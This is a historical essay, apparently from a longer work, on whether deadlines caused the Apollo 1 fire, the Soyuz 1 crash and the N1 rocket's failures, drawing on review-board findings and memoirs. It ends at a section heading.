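Most of the studies NASA used were about fires in space. On the ground, the cabin pressure had to be slightly above the outside air pressure to drive out the nitrogen and seal the hatch. NASA therefore applied an argument that had been reasonable for oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch to oxygen at 16.7. It had also tested the flammability of the cabin's materials only at the lower pressure, according to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*. The spacecraft carried no fire extinguisher. Engineers had tried at least four ways of putting out a spacecraft fire and rejected them all, according to Stanford's *Further Study Of Fire Problem In Spacecraft*.

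NASA classed a test as hazardous if it involved fuelled vehicles, hypergolic propellants, supercold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or altitude chambers. The rehearsal involved none of these. In September the crew had asked to practise their emergency escape during this test, because NASA classed the next one, with a fuelled rocket, as dangerous. Neither the planners nor the crew seem to have considered the cabin's atmosphere a hazard.

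### The test of 27 January

The rehearsal was called the plugs-out test because technicians were to disconnect the spacecraft's outside cables and see whether it could run on its own power. They switched on its systems at 7:55 in the morning. The main events of the afternoon, in local time, come from NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which the board submitted on 5 April 1967:

- 1:00 p.m.: Grissom climbed in, followed by the others, and noticed a sour smell in his oxygen supply. Controllers stopped the countdown at 1:20 to take a sample and resumed it at 2:42. Investigators later found that the smell had nothing to do with the fire.
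- 2:45 p.m.: With the hatches going on, the crew and technicians began replacing the cabin air with pure oxygen.
- 5:40 p.m.: Controllers stopped the countdown again because they were having trouble talking to the crew and to one another. One microphone in the spacecraft would not switch off.
- 6:20 p.m.: Everything was ready for the switch to internal power except the communications, and the countdown waited at ten minutes before the simulated launch.
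- 6:30:55 p.m.: Instruments recorded a brief electrical disturbance.
- 6:31:05 p.m.: One of the crew reported a fire.
- 6:31:19 p.m.: The cabin wall burst at a pressure of at least 29 pounds per square inch.
- 6:31:30 p.m.: By about this time the gas in the cabin was lethal.

Only 25 seconds passed between the report and the last of these times. White, in the middle seat, seems to have reached for the hatch, as the emergency procedure required. Grissom, on the left, was supposed to open the vent valve, but it was behind a wall of flame. The board calculated that opening the valve would have delayed the rupture by less than a second.

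When the cabin burst, flames spread into the surrounding room and the technicians ran. They had good reason to fear that the escape rocket above the spacecraft would ignite. Most of the nearest workers came back within about a minute and removed the hatches largely by touch. They took turns because their masks were made for toxic fumes, not thick smoke. They opened the last hatch at about 6:36. Firemen arrived shortly before 6:40, and doctors a few minutes after that. The crew had died from breathing toxic gases, with burns as a contributing cause.

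### What the review board found

Floyd Thompson, the director of NASA's Langley Research Center, led the review board. Its investigators took the spacecraft apart, removing more than 1,000 items, and burned a full-size mock-up in a fire that closely matched the real one. They never identified the spark. The board thought the most probable source was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side, close to the unit that controlled the cabin's oxygen and temperature. A power cable there ran under the edge of a small metal door and could have rubbed against it, but the fire had destroyed both.

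The board was more certain about the state of the spacecraft. An engineering order is an instruction to change a design or do a piece of work, and NASA's report gives these figures for the one Grissom's crew was to fly:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Significant engineering orders unfinished at delivery in August 1966 | 113 |
| Engineering orders issued after delivery | 623 |
| Orders among those 623 missing from the spacecraft's records on the day of the fire | 22 |
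| Recorded coolant leaks or spills | 6, totalling 90 ounces |
| Pages of revised test procedure issued the evening before the test | 209 |
| Further pages issued on the morning of the test | 4 |

Nobody knew how many items in total were still open when the spacecraft left the factory. The board found poor wiring, uncertified equipment and a wrench socket left inside the spacecraft. Nobody had signed the list of what had to be complete before the test, although the managers had agreed verbally to go ahead.

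The board concluded that the late pages had not contributed to the fire, though they kept people from learning the procedure properly. It found no evidence that leaked coolant had started the fire. It warned against reading too much into the amount of repair work, since Apollo was far more complex than the earlier Gemini spacecraft. But it inferred that North American might not have finished designing, testing and building the vehicle properly before shipping it.

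The board wrote that the Apollo team had been so devoted to the hard problems of space travel that it neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Its findings do not name the schedule as a cause. This is only limited evidence that the schedule played no part, because six of the eight board members worked for NASA, and members of Congress complained that the board had not examined whether weak management had allowed the danger to build up. The board was still more independent than Brezhnev's commission at Baikonur, and its findings were public.

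At the congressional hearings, Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, said that six years of successful flights had dulled people's alertness to fire, Time reported. The astronaut Frank Borman, who had served on the review board, told a U.S. Senate hearing that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience testing with pure oxygen and had overlooked the danger of combining it with flammable materials and a spark. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wrote in its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) that it could find no adequate explanation for NASA's failure to class the test as hazardous. It attributed the failure to overconfidence and complacency after a long run of successes.

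### Who had warned of it

Specialists had known about the fire danger for years. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, told NASA in a survey of cabin atmospheres that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen. That year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in a journal that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter in a NASA history of the launch centre, describes both papers and lists several oxygen fires at other laboratories between 1964 and 1966. An Apollo environmental control system also caught fire during a test in April 1966, and investigators recommended choosing materials more carefully. NASA did not change its list of hazardous tests in response to these warnings and fires.

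At a review on 19 August 1966, a week before North American delivered the spacecraft, the crew told Shea they were worried about the amount of nylon and Velcro in the cabin. Shea passed the spacecraft but told his staff to have the company remove the flammable material. He did not follow up himself. The astronaut Buzz Aldrin later wrote that workers took the material out and put it back before delivery. If so, the nylon ended up in the cabin even though the crew had warned the right man and he had agreed with them. After the fire, the board found that NASA's specification and North American's differed on which flammable materials the cabin could contain and where.

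The most relevant warning on record came from Hilliard Paige of General Electric, who told Shea in September 1966 that a spacecraft fire on the ground was a real possibility. *Tragedy and Recovery*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, mentions this in half a sentence and describes no response. Borman later testified that nobody had seriously considered the extra hazard of flammable materials and pressurised oxygen on the ground. Paige and Hendel had considered it, but the people in charge of the test did not act on their concern. Three weeks before the fire, NASA's medical director, Charles Berry, complained that hazardous materials were harder to get rid of in Apollo than in the two earlier spacecraft.

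Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American at the launch centre, made the best-known complaints, but they were much less specific. He recorded poor workmanship, dirt, improper testing and broken safety rules. In December 1966 he described these problems to a fellow hospital patient, who worked for NASA and reported the conversation. An official interviewed Baron, and the launch centre's managers passed his allegations to North American. The company met him and then dismissed him on 5 January. By then he had leaked his findings to the press. On 24 January he gave NASA a 57-page report. Rocco Petrone, a senior manager at the launch centre, received a copy two days later, the day before the fire.

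Some company officials later told Congress that about half of Baron's charges were well founded. John Hansel, the head of quality control whom Baron had hoped to reach, called him conscientious but too much of a perfectionist. Baron's congressional testimony in April relied heavily on hearsay, and a colleague who he said knew the fire's exact cause denied knowing it. Six days after testifying, Baron and his family died when their car and a train collided. His general account of careless work matches the board's, but he gave NASA no specific reason to stop the test on 27 January.

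The backup crew tested the spacecraft in an altitude chamber on 30 December, and accounts differ on whether they gave a warning about it. The board recorded that they were satisfied with the spacecraft. According to a later book by the astronaut James Lovell and the journalist Jeffrey Kluger, the crew's commander, Walter Schirra, told Grissom and Shea that it made him uncomfortable, although he could not point to anything wrong. Both accounts may be true, but an unexplained feeling gave a manager little to act on.

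### Haste and blindness

Senator William Fulbright called the goal of reaching the Moon by 1970 inflexible and meaningless, and said it was the root cause of the tragedy. The main evidence for this view is the condition of the spacecraft. North American shipped it unfinished, and NASA accepted it that way. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, teams at the launch centre worked around the clock from August to January with only Christmas and New Year's Day off, while as many men as could fit went in and out of the cabin making changes. Soft wire insulation does not last well in those conditions. With more time, North American could have finished more of the work in the factory, where technicians had better access to the wiring and pipes.

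This makes it plausible that haste helped cause the spark, though nobody can prove it without knowing where the spark occurred. But arcs could occur even in a carefully built spacecraft, and the board treated them as impossible to eliminate. The astronauts died because one small fault could set fire to the whole cabin before anyone could open the hatch.

There is stronger evidence that managers and engineers had failed to see this danger. The crew chose this test for their escape practice. Shea and Donald Slayton, who supervised the astronauts, had both thought of sitting in the spacecraft with them that afternoon to learn more about how it worked. Borman said afterwards that he would not have been afraid to get in. Kurt Debus, the director of the launch centre, told Congress that his staff had considered the possibility of a fire but had no idea how violent or fast it would be. In earlier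 tests, they had also seen the same spacecraft spend four periods, totalling six and a quarter hours, in pure oxygen above sea-level pressure without trouble.

These witnesses had an interest in calling the failure an honest oversight, since the alternative was negligence. Still, their account fits their conduct before the fire, because people who knowingly run a dangerous test to save time do not usually volunteer to sit in it.

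A deadline can also make people less curious. Seamans later thought that NASA's worst engineering mistake was not setting fire to a mock-up of the command module before the test. A programme with more time might have thought of doing so, but there is no sign that anyone at NASA proposed it and was overruled because of the schedule. NASA had assumed that there could be no fire without an ignition source, and by that reasoning it had no need to learn how fast a fire would spread.

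A less hurried programme might have waited to put a crew on board until the next version of the spacecraft, which was already due to have a new, outward-opening hatch. Astronauts had asked for that hatch to make spacewalks and leaving the cabin after landing easier, but it could also have given the crew a chance to escape the fire. Nobody is known to have suggested waiting because of the hatch.

Kennedy set the deadline for the landing, and Mueller's office set the dates for individual flights. The mission had already missed its 1966 date, and nobody in the White House is named in the available accounts as having insisted on the 21 February launch date. Shea received two specific objections before the test, the crew's complaint about flammable materials and Paige's warning about fires on the ground. Neither objection is recorded as a request to postpone the test. Shea accepted the crew's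 complaint and ordered a remedy, but it did not last. No known document shows that he set Paige's warning aside to save time.

The evidence that a deadline overrode a safety objection is therefore weaker here than for the R-16, where there was at least a proposal to drain the missile, which was refused. Schedule pressure probably worsened the wiring and plumbing, and it may have left managers less time to think about fire. It does not explain the use of pure oxygen, which NASA had used on the launch pad since Alan Shepard's flight of 5 May 1961, twenty days before Kennedy announced his goal.

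## Soyuz 1 and the Apollo stand-down, 1967 to 1969

On 9 March 1967, six weeks after the Apollo fire, General Nikolai Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that Soviet cosmonauts would fly again that spring. Kamanin, who ran their training, said that the Soviet programme was not tied to a date and implied that haste had killed the three Americans. On 24 April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died at the end of the first crewed flight of Soyuz, a new spacecraft.

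Both countries then stood down, halting crewed flights while engineers investigated the failures and changed the designs, and both sent people into space again in October 1968. NASA recovered under the same Kennedy deadline that had applied on the day of the fire, which suggests that a political deadline alone is not enough to cause an accident.

### Three failed tests

Soyuz was built to dock with another spacecraft in orbit, which Soviet Moon crews would need to do. A decree of August 1965 called for the first crewed flight in the second quarter of 1966, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018). Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. Factory tests of the first complete spacecraft should have taken 40 days but lasted from May to the end of August. They turned up 2,123 technical problems, about a third of which required hardware changes, according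 to RussianSpaceWeb's *Building early Soyuz*.

Some decisions that summer openly put the schedule first. The hatch was too narrow for a cosmonaut in a spacesuit and backpack. According to Siddiqi's history for NASA, Mishin and a deputy minister refused to widen it on the first few spacecraft because the change would take months. The cosmonauts were to wear the pack at the waist instead.

Three uncrewed launches followed, and all of them failed:

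- On 28 November 1966 the first Soyuz reached orbit and lost most of the propellant for its main steering thrusters within fifteen minutes. It came down on a path towards China, and its self-destruct charge blew it up.
- On 14 December the second never left the ground. Its rocket shut down at ignition, and 27 minutes later, with workers back at the pad, the emergency escape system fired. The fire destroyed the rocket and the pad and killed an army major.
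- On 7 February 1967 the third reached orbit, but at the end of its flight it came down on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base and sank. A crew would have died during the descent, since Soyuz cosmonauts were not going to wear spacesuits.

Specialists had expected to finish testing the escape system on 10 January 1967. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the commission in charge told them to finish by 5 January, but saw no reason to delay the December launch until then. Engineers had test-fired the system three days before the accident, but with the spacecraft's propellant tanks empty, so they did not learn that it could set a fuelled spacecraft alight.

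The cautious next step was a fourth uncrewed flight. Mishin consulted the organisations that had built the spacecraft's systems, and most recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Many officials thought a pilot could have dealt with most of the faults in orbit. That was reasonable for the thrusters and sensors, but no pilot could have repaired the hole in the heat shield. Engineers traced the hole to a badly fitted plug and made the next shields in one piece.

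Ivan Prudnikov, a department head in Mishin's bureau, objected that the new shield had not been tested enough. General Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site, and General Aleksandr Mrykin also opposed the launch at other stages. Majority votes overruled all three, according to Siddiqi's *Fifty years later* in The Space Review. None of them had warned that the parachute might fail.

### Who wanted the flight in April

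The plan was to launch Komarov alone in Soyuz 1 and three more cosmonauts in Soyuz 2 a day later. The spacecraft would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would transfer to Soyuz 1 and return with Komarov. Engineers had drawn up this mission in 1965 for their own reasons, but by 1967 there were also political reasons to fly it. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten two-man Gemini missions. May Day was approaching, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution was in November. Leonid Brezhnev, now the Party leader, was also due at a meeting of communist parties in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in late April.

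Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that Russian authors have named Dmitry Ustinov, the Party secretary responsible for the rocket industry, as the man who pressed Mishin to fly by the eve of that meeting. But Mishin's own notes show Komarov himself pushing for crewed flights as soon as possible. Ustinov sounded anxious about the launch when Mishin telephoned him on 14 April. In 1990 Mishin complained of ignorant officials who had always shouted at engineers to hurry, but he denied that the pressure had led his staff into mistakes. Siddiqi thinks implicit pressure mattered more than any order, because senior designers could lose their jobs if the leadership was unhappy.

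On the day of that telephone call, technical managers told the State Commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The Space Review takes the figure from Mishin's diary. Kamanin wrote in his journal the next day that he was not fully confident in the flight but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". He assumed that doubters had to prove the flight was dangerous, although no Soyuz had yet completed a successful mission.

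### The flight and the parachute

Soyuz 1 lifted off at 3:35 a.m. Moscow time on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, which left it short of power and unbalanced, and two of its three systems for finding its orientation had problems. The State Commission cancelled Soyuz 2. After one failed attempt to return, Komarov lined the spacecraft up by hand, using a procedure no cosmonaut had practised, and fired the engine to bring it back to Earth.

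A small parachute opened to slow the capsule but could not pull the main parachute out of its container. The capsule detected that it was falling too fast and released the reserve, which tangled with the small parachute still flying above it and never filled. Komarov hit the ground at about 40 metres per second.

The official inquiry decided that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container and gripped the parachute inside. Designers had expected a pull of no more than 1,500 kilograms to free it, but later experiments showed that it took nearly 2,800 (Zaitsev, 2007, *The First Soyuz Mission Forty Years On*). Four drops from aircraft had not revealed the fault. The uncrewed flights had not revealed it either, because the first capsule blew up, the second never flew and a hole in the third let the pressure even out.

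Chertok, Mishin's deputy, later gave another explanation. He believed that the factory had baked the heat-shield coating onto the capsules without proper covers on the parachute containers, and that sticky resin had roughened their inside walls. Siddiqi preferred this version in 2000 but left the matter open in his later article. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident*, Konstantin Feoktistov, another leading Soyuz designer, doubted Chertok's explanation because nothing in the production records supported it.

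On either account, Soyuz 2 probably had the same defect, and its crew would have died too. One more uncrewed flight with an intact capsule would therefore probably have crashed and exposed the problem. Prudnikov was worried about the wrong part, but a flight to test his heat shield would also have tested the parachute. The link between the accident and a skipped test is therefore stronger here than in anything known about the R-16 or Apollo 1. The claim that the engineers skipped the test because of the date is still an inference, since most of them said they trusted the spacecraft.

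### The claim of 203 faults

In the best-known story about Soyuz 1, Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup, and senior technicians inspected the spacecraft and listed 203 structural faults in a ten-page memo that nobody dared show their superiors. IFLScience's *The Last Transmission of Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* traces the figure to *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, and calls the claim heavily disputed. The main witness for it was Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer who had been one of Gagarin's minders and who spoke to Doran and Bizony about thirty years later.

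Siddiqi said most of the book's claims about the flight had been debunked. His point-by-point reply, printed in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, does not address the memo. Bizony defended Russayev in SpaceNews as a decent and reliable source, but regretted giving so much space to a supposed American eavesdropper who said he had heard Komarov in distress.

None of these accounts cites a copy of the memo. The figure of 203 faults is believable, given the 2,123 problems found in the first spacecraft and the 101 reported nine days before launch. But the memo would add little to the diaries, which already show that officials knew the spacecraft had many defects.

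The flight itself is better documented. A Russian archive holds recordings of Komarov's conversations with the main control centre. The journalist Leonard David reported that a sixteen-page typed journal of the radio traffic, from Kamanin's papers, appeared at an auction in 2018. According to The Space Review, Komarov sounds calm throughout the recordings, which contain no farewell to his wife and no call from the prime minister. Nobody knows what he said in his last minutes, because his tape recorder burned and the radio antennas he needed were in the lines of the parachute that never opened.

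### The Soviet halt

The government stopped all crewed flights, which also delayed the two Soviet Moon projects. The commission recommended a larger, conical parachute container with polished walls, and recommended that technicians photograph each step of the packing. The factory also began removing the containers before it baked the capsules. This addressed the cause Chertok suspected, which the official report never mentioned. According to Siddiqi, factory workers who knew about the lapse had kept quiet to protect themselves. The parachute designer, Fyodor Tkachev, lost his job.

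On 30 October 1967, a week before the anniversary of the Revolution, two uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft docked automatically, so the Soviet Union could mark the occasion in space without risking a crew. Three more uncrewed tests followed in 1968 before Georgy Beregovoi flew Soyuz 3 that October. In January 1969 the crews of Soyuz 4 and 5 carried out the docking and transfer planned for Komarov's mission.

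### What NASA changed

NASA abandoned the version of the spacecraft that had burned and waited for the next one, which North American was already building for flights to the Moon. Engineers recommended more than 1,800 changes to it and made about 1,300 of them in time for Apollo 7, the first crewed flight after the fire.

| | Apollo 1, January 1967 | Apollo 7, October 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch | Three layers, the innermost opening inwards; at least 90 seconds to open | One outward-opening hatch; 7 seconds from inside |
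| Cabin gas on the pad | Pure oxygen | 60 per cent oxygen, 40 per cent nitrogen |
| Materials | Nylon nets, Velcro, plastic switches | Mostly non-flammable materials, metal switches |
| High-pressure oxygen pipes | Aluminium | Stainless steel |
| Wiring | Largely exposed to wear in the cabin | Protective covers |
| Fire equipment | No extinguisher | Firefighting equipment and an emergency oxygen supply |
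| Plugs-out test | Sealed hatch; not classed as hazardous | Open hatch |

The gas mixture was a compromise. NASA still wanted pure oxygen at low pressure in space, for the reasons Shea's team had given in 1965, and changing that would have required a new life-support system. But this time engineers set fire to full-size mock-ups in different gases before they chose one. The mixture still held nearly three times as much oxygen as ordinary air at the same pressure. The spacecraft replaced it with pure oxygen during the first hours of the flight.

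NASA also changed who could approve work on the spacecraft. George Low, who replaced Shea, chaired a board that had to approve every design change. NASA appointed a safety director for human spaceflight, and Congress set up an outside panel to advise on hazards. Walter Schirra, the commander of Apollo 7, and his crew spent long periods at North American's factory inspecting their spacecraft as it was built, and after the fire few managers were willing to refuse him.

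On Apollo 7's launch day, the wind was strong enough to blow the capsule back over land if the crew had to abort, and its old-style couches gave poor protection in a hard landing. Schirra thought NASA should postpone the launch, but managers overruled him and waived the wind rule, and he gave way. The mission flew safely for eleven days.

### All-up testing and Apollo 6

NASA had taken its most important step toward meeting Kennedy's deadline in 1963. Wernher von Braun's team at Marshall normally tested a rocket one stage at a time, flying the first stage under dummy upper stages and adding a live one only when the first had worked. After his staff warned him that the landing would probably slip past 1970, Mueller ordered all-up testing instead, in which the Saturn V would fly with all its stages live and a working spacecraft from its first flight.

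All-up testing, in which every stage is live from the first flight, saved several launches. There was also an engineering argument for it. A test with a dummy stage can't show how the real one will start in flight, and if the lower stages work, an all-up flight tests everything above them. But an early failure destroys more hardware and may leave the upper stages untested. NASA reduced that risk by firing each stage on the ground first.

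The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967, as Apollo 4. The second, Apollo 6, flew on 4 April 1968 and had three serious faults. The first stage shook lengthwise about five times a second, hard enough that doctors worried about a future crew. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. The third stage then failed to restart, as it would need to on a real mission to send the astronauts to the Moon.

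Engineers traced the engine trouble to thin fuel lines that fed the igniters. In ground tests, frost had formed on the very cold lines and damped their vibration, but in a vacuum no frost formed and they broke. A second engine, which was healthy, had stopped because crossed wires sent it the shutdown signal meant for the failing one. The engineers strengthened the lines, corrected the wiring and used helium in the first stage's oxygen feed to absorb the shaking. They tested these repairs on the ground, but no Saturn V had flown with them when NASA decided to put people on the third rocket.

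### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

NASA had planned to test the lunar module, the landing craft, in Earth orbit on Apollo 8. By the summer of 1968 the module was running late, and in August Low proposed sending Apollo 8 into orbit around the Moon without it.

His case was mostly practical. If Apollo 7 went well, the command module would be ready by December, and a second flight around the Earth would teach NASA little. A trip to the Moon would test navigation, communications and temperature control over the real distance, all of which had to work before anyone could land. Von Braun reasoned that once NASA had decided to put a crew on the rocket, it made little difference how far they went. Distance made little difference to the risk of the launch, but it mattered more afterwards, because the crew would depend on a single engine to leave lunar orbit and would be days from home if anything else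 broke.

NASA's leaders also had reports about Soviet plans. In December 1967 an American satellite photographed an N1 Moon rocket on its pad. NASA writes that this and similar intelligence, which Webb had seen, influenced several important decisions in the following months. The rocket was a mock-up, and the photograph could not show how far behind the Soviet landing programme was. American officials also worried that cosmonauts might fly around the Moon without landing, which needed only a smaller rocket. That fear was better founded, as the uncrewed Zond 5 carried two tortoises around the Moon and back in September 1968.

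Low made his proposal before Zond 5 flew, so the Soviet flight cannot have prompted the idea, though it may have made it easier to approve. Bizony argues that NASA accelerated Apollo 8 because it feared a Soviet flight. The lunar module's delay was another reason to do so, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Webb was reluctant when he first heard the plan. NASA let the preparations go ahead but did not commit to the mission until November, after Apollo 7 had landed. Apollo 8 left on 21 December 1968 and circled the Moon ten times. Its success does not show whether the risk was sensible. In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module, which Apollo 8 had not carried, as a lifeboat.

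### The same deadline before and after the fire

Kennedy's deadline stayed the same between January 1967 and July 1969. NASA was working to it when it accepted Grissom's unfinished spacecraft, rebuilt the next one and sent Apollo 8 to the Moon, so the deadline alone cannot explain why these decisions turned out so differently.

Money explains part of the difference between the two programmes. NASA had a better spacecraft already in production, and it could afford to burn mock-ups, drop capsules and keep a crew in a vacuum chamber for eight days. Mishin's bureau had lost three spacecraft and a launch pad in three test attempts, and it could get another test vehicle only by taking one intended for a crew.

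The American inquiry was also public, so managers had to answer for each hazard it identified. Soviet engineers fixed their parachute without public scrutiny, and their eighteen-month halt was nearly as long as NASA's twenty-month one. Secrecy did more harm before the Soyuz accident than after it. No legislature or newspaper could ask why a man was about to fly in a spacecraft that had already failed three times, and the people who did ask were subordinates and in the minority.

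Officials in both countries had the authority to stop a launch. The State Commission cancelled Soyuz 2 within a day of Komarov's launch, which probably saved three lives. NASA waited for the result of Apollo 7 before giving final approval for Apollo 8. The State Commission also had results from three uncrewed Soyuz tests before April 1967, but it launched Komarov even though all three had gone badly.

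NASA also had more time. When the fire happened, its schedule put the landing a year before Kennedy's deadline. The repairs and the late lunar module used up about seven months of that year, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. Mishin had no such margin in February 1967, when he could have made another test flight or put a crew in orbit by May Day, but probably not both.

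## The N1 Moon rocket, 1960 to 1976

The Soviet Union built the N1 rocket to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. With its lunar spacecraft on top, it stood 105 metres tall and weighed about 2,800 tonnes, and its first stage had thirty engines. It flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, never with a crew, and failed each time before the first stage finished firing. Nobody died in these flights, but one wrecked a launch pad.

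Engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground before launching it. A senior colleague of Korolev had fought for such a test and lost. The evidence that a test was dropped is clearer here than for the R-16 or Apollo 1, but it is harder to say why Korolev dropped it, because he was short of time and money. Much of the evidence comes from Chertok, who led control systems work in Korolev's bureau. He took part in many of the arguments, was responsible for one of the systems that failed, and reconstructed some conversations from memory decades later.

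### A rocket before a mission

In June 1960 a government decree ordered a series of heavy rockets, the largest of which was to put 60 to 80 tonnes into Earth orbit. Korolev and the other chief designers had proposed the 80-tonne figure. Chertok calls this figure their first design error, because they chose what they dared to promise instead of working backwards from what a crew would need to land on the Moon and return. A Moon landing was not yet the rocket's main purpose. When Korolev presented the N1 to an expert commission in 1962, he put defence uses first, including several hundred satellites to detect and destroy enemy missiles, but the Ministry of Defence was not interested.

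The schedule was already unrealistic. On 13 May 1961, twelve days before Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing, the Soviet leadership ordered the N1 for 1965. In April 1962 it cut the project back to a paper design, and in September it restored the 1965 date for the first flights. Vladimir Barmin, who was designing the launch site, told Korolev that he had the right to hand over the site on 31 December 1965. That would leave no time to prepare and launch a rocket that year, but Korolev did not ask for a later date.

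According to Smithsonian magazine, Korolev first made a crewed landing a priority in July 1963. Soviet managers became alarmed in May 1964, when NASA put a test model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Khrushchev told Korolev not to let the Americans have the Moon, and on 3 August 1964 a decree made a landing the N1's most important task. By then NASA had been working towards its own landing for more than three years. The N1's first test flight was planned for 1966 and the Soviet landing for 1967 or 1968.

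Korolev was at least as attached to these dates as his superiors. In 1963 he and other chief designers drafted a decree that would set the landing for 1967. Valery Kalmykov, the minister in charge of radio electronics, asked Chertok whether they really expected cosmonauts to be back from the Moon and standing on Lenin's Mausoleum on 7 November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. Chertok admitted he was not sure, but said the project might drag on for ever if they proposed a later date. Kalmykov thought they needed six or seven years and wrote to the Central Committee to suggest a postponement. Korolev was furious and sent the Committee a letter of protest.

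The designers also understated the cost. Officials had warned them not to frighten the Politburo by asking for many billions of roubles. One adviser recommended starting production and involving as many organisations as possible, because hardly anyone would then dare to close the project.

### The feud over engines

Valentin Glushko had designed the R-7's engines and was the country's leading authority on rocket engines. For the N1 he offered very large engines burning storable, toxic propellants of the kind used in the R-16. Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Glushko argued that a kerosene engine of the same size would take far too long to develop, and he was already building storable-propellant engines for missiles. Korolev's side could point to the danger of Glushko's propellants. Chertok later remarked that if a rocket as large as the N1 had crashed near its pad with them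 on board, the area would have been a dead zone for 15 to 20 years.

In the summer of 1960 Lev Grishin, the official who would die after the R-16 explosion that autumn, brought the two men together in his office to settle their argument. They insulted each other so violently that Grishin and the two other witnesses went out to wait in the corridor.

A commission sided with Korolev in 1962 and gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed jet engines for aircraft. His NK-15 got more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than the engines in the first stage of the Saturn V, and ran at about twice the chamber pressure. But each NK-15 produced only about 150 tonnes of thrust, compared with about 690 tonnes for the American engine, so the N1 needed far more of them. Kuznetsov's bureau had no experience with rocket engines of this kind and lacked the stands to test them. At a meeting of chief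 designers in June 1964, he said he would be grateful for Glushko's advice and the use of his stands, but Glushko did not reply.

Glushko instead joined Vladimir Chelomei, another chief designer, who was proposing a rival Moon rocket. In 1967 they got approval to work on it, even though the N1 was well under way. Smithsonian magazine compares this to a NASA contractor losing a competition but continuing to build its own version.

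The first N1 design had 24 engines in a ring around the base of the first stage and could put 75 tonnes into orbit. Korolev's designers planned to launch three N1s and assemble the lunar expedition in orbit. Korolev gave up this plan to make the project simpler and cheaper, partly because he expected critics to compare it with the Americans' single launch. One N1 now had to carry everything, and 75 tonnes was not enough. The designers put six more engines inside the ring, which together with other changes raised the calculated payload to between 90 and 95 tonnes. That was still only enough to land one cosmonaut while a second waited in lunar orbit.

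### The missing test stand

The first stage was too large to move to or from the launch range at Tyuratam by rail, ship or air, so workers had to weld its tanks and assemble it there. The country's main test stands were at Zagorsk, near Moscow. To test-fire the whole stage, the programme would have had to build a second factory at Zagorsk, build a new stand at Tyuratam, or adapt one of the N1's two launch pads. Each option would have taken time and money.

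A draft of the September 1962 decree included a test stand for the first stage. Officials deleted it, with Korolev's consent, while they were negotiating the text. Korolev hoped to avoid building very expensive new stands by testing single engines on the existing ones. Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing, accepted this at first but then began to demand a stand for every stage, including the first with all its engines running. He estimated that a first-stage stand would cost a hundred million roubles and take at least three or four years, so no test firing could take place before 1968.

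In December 1964 Chertok tried to raise the subject with Korolev. He recalls Korolev replying that he understood perfectly well what a stand would be good for, but that they had no right to ask for one if they wanted the rocket built at all. "You all want to be squeaky clean," Korolev told him.

Voskresensky and Korolev had already quarrelled so badly that, according to Smithsonian magazine, Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Korolev later apologised, but Voskresensky resigned in 1964 rather than work on the N1. Korolev's other deputies sympathised with Voskresensky, but none supported him in public.

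The N1 did not fly until February 1969. If Voskresensky's estimate was right, engineers could have started firing first stages several months earlier on a stand ordered in 1964. Korolev was trying to keep to a 1966 launch date, which the rocket missed by more than two years. He could not have known it would be so late, and building a stand might also have caused delays, since the military builders at Tyuratam were already behind with the factory and the launch pads. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed the rocket industry's main research institute, gave Chertok another explanation in 1996. He thought Korolev wanted a very large rocket as soon as possible, even one that could not manage the Moon landing, and meant to propose better missions once it was flying.

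The upper stages were small enough to test at Zagorsk. By early 1969 engineers had fired a full-scale second stage once, with all eight engines, and a third stage three times.

### What thirty engines do to the odds

If each engine were 99 per cent reliable and one engine's failure had no effect on the others, the chance of all thirty working would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Roughly one launch in four would lose at least one engine.

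The N1's designers expected this and gave the first stage about a quarter more thrust than it needed. It could keep flying after losing four engines, even at lift-off. Whenever one engine failed, the control system also shut down the engine opposite, to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket could therefore survive any two failures, which would cost it at most four engines. With engines that are 99 per cent reliable, the chances are:

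| Engines that fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0 per cent |
| One | 22.4 per cent |
| Two | 3.3 per cent |
| Two or fewer | 99.7 per cent |

By this calculation, a rocket that has thirty engines and can fly without two of them is safer than one with a single engine of the same quality, but only if the engines are reliable enough. If each is only 95 per cent reliable, the chance of losing no more than two falls to 81 per cent.

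The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, which is much harder to justify for thirty engines packed into one compartment. A fire can burn through the cables of a dozen engines, vibration from one engine can crack its neighbour's pipes, and a faulty command can reach all of them. If one launch in twenty has such a fault, the chance of success drops from 99.7 to about 95 per cent, and making each engine more reliable hardly improves it. Extra engines do not help either, and they add pipes that can leak and pumps that can explode.

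Testing engines individually can show how often one fails by itself, but very little about how thirty engines affect one another. Engineers have to run the engines together to learn that.

### The monitoring system and the untested engines

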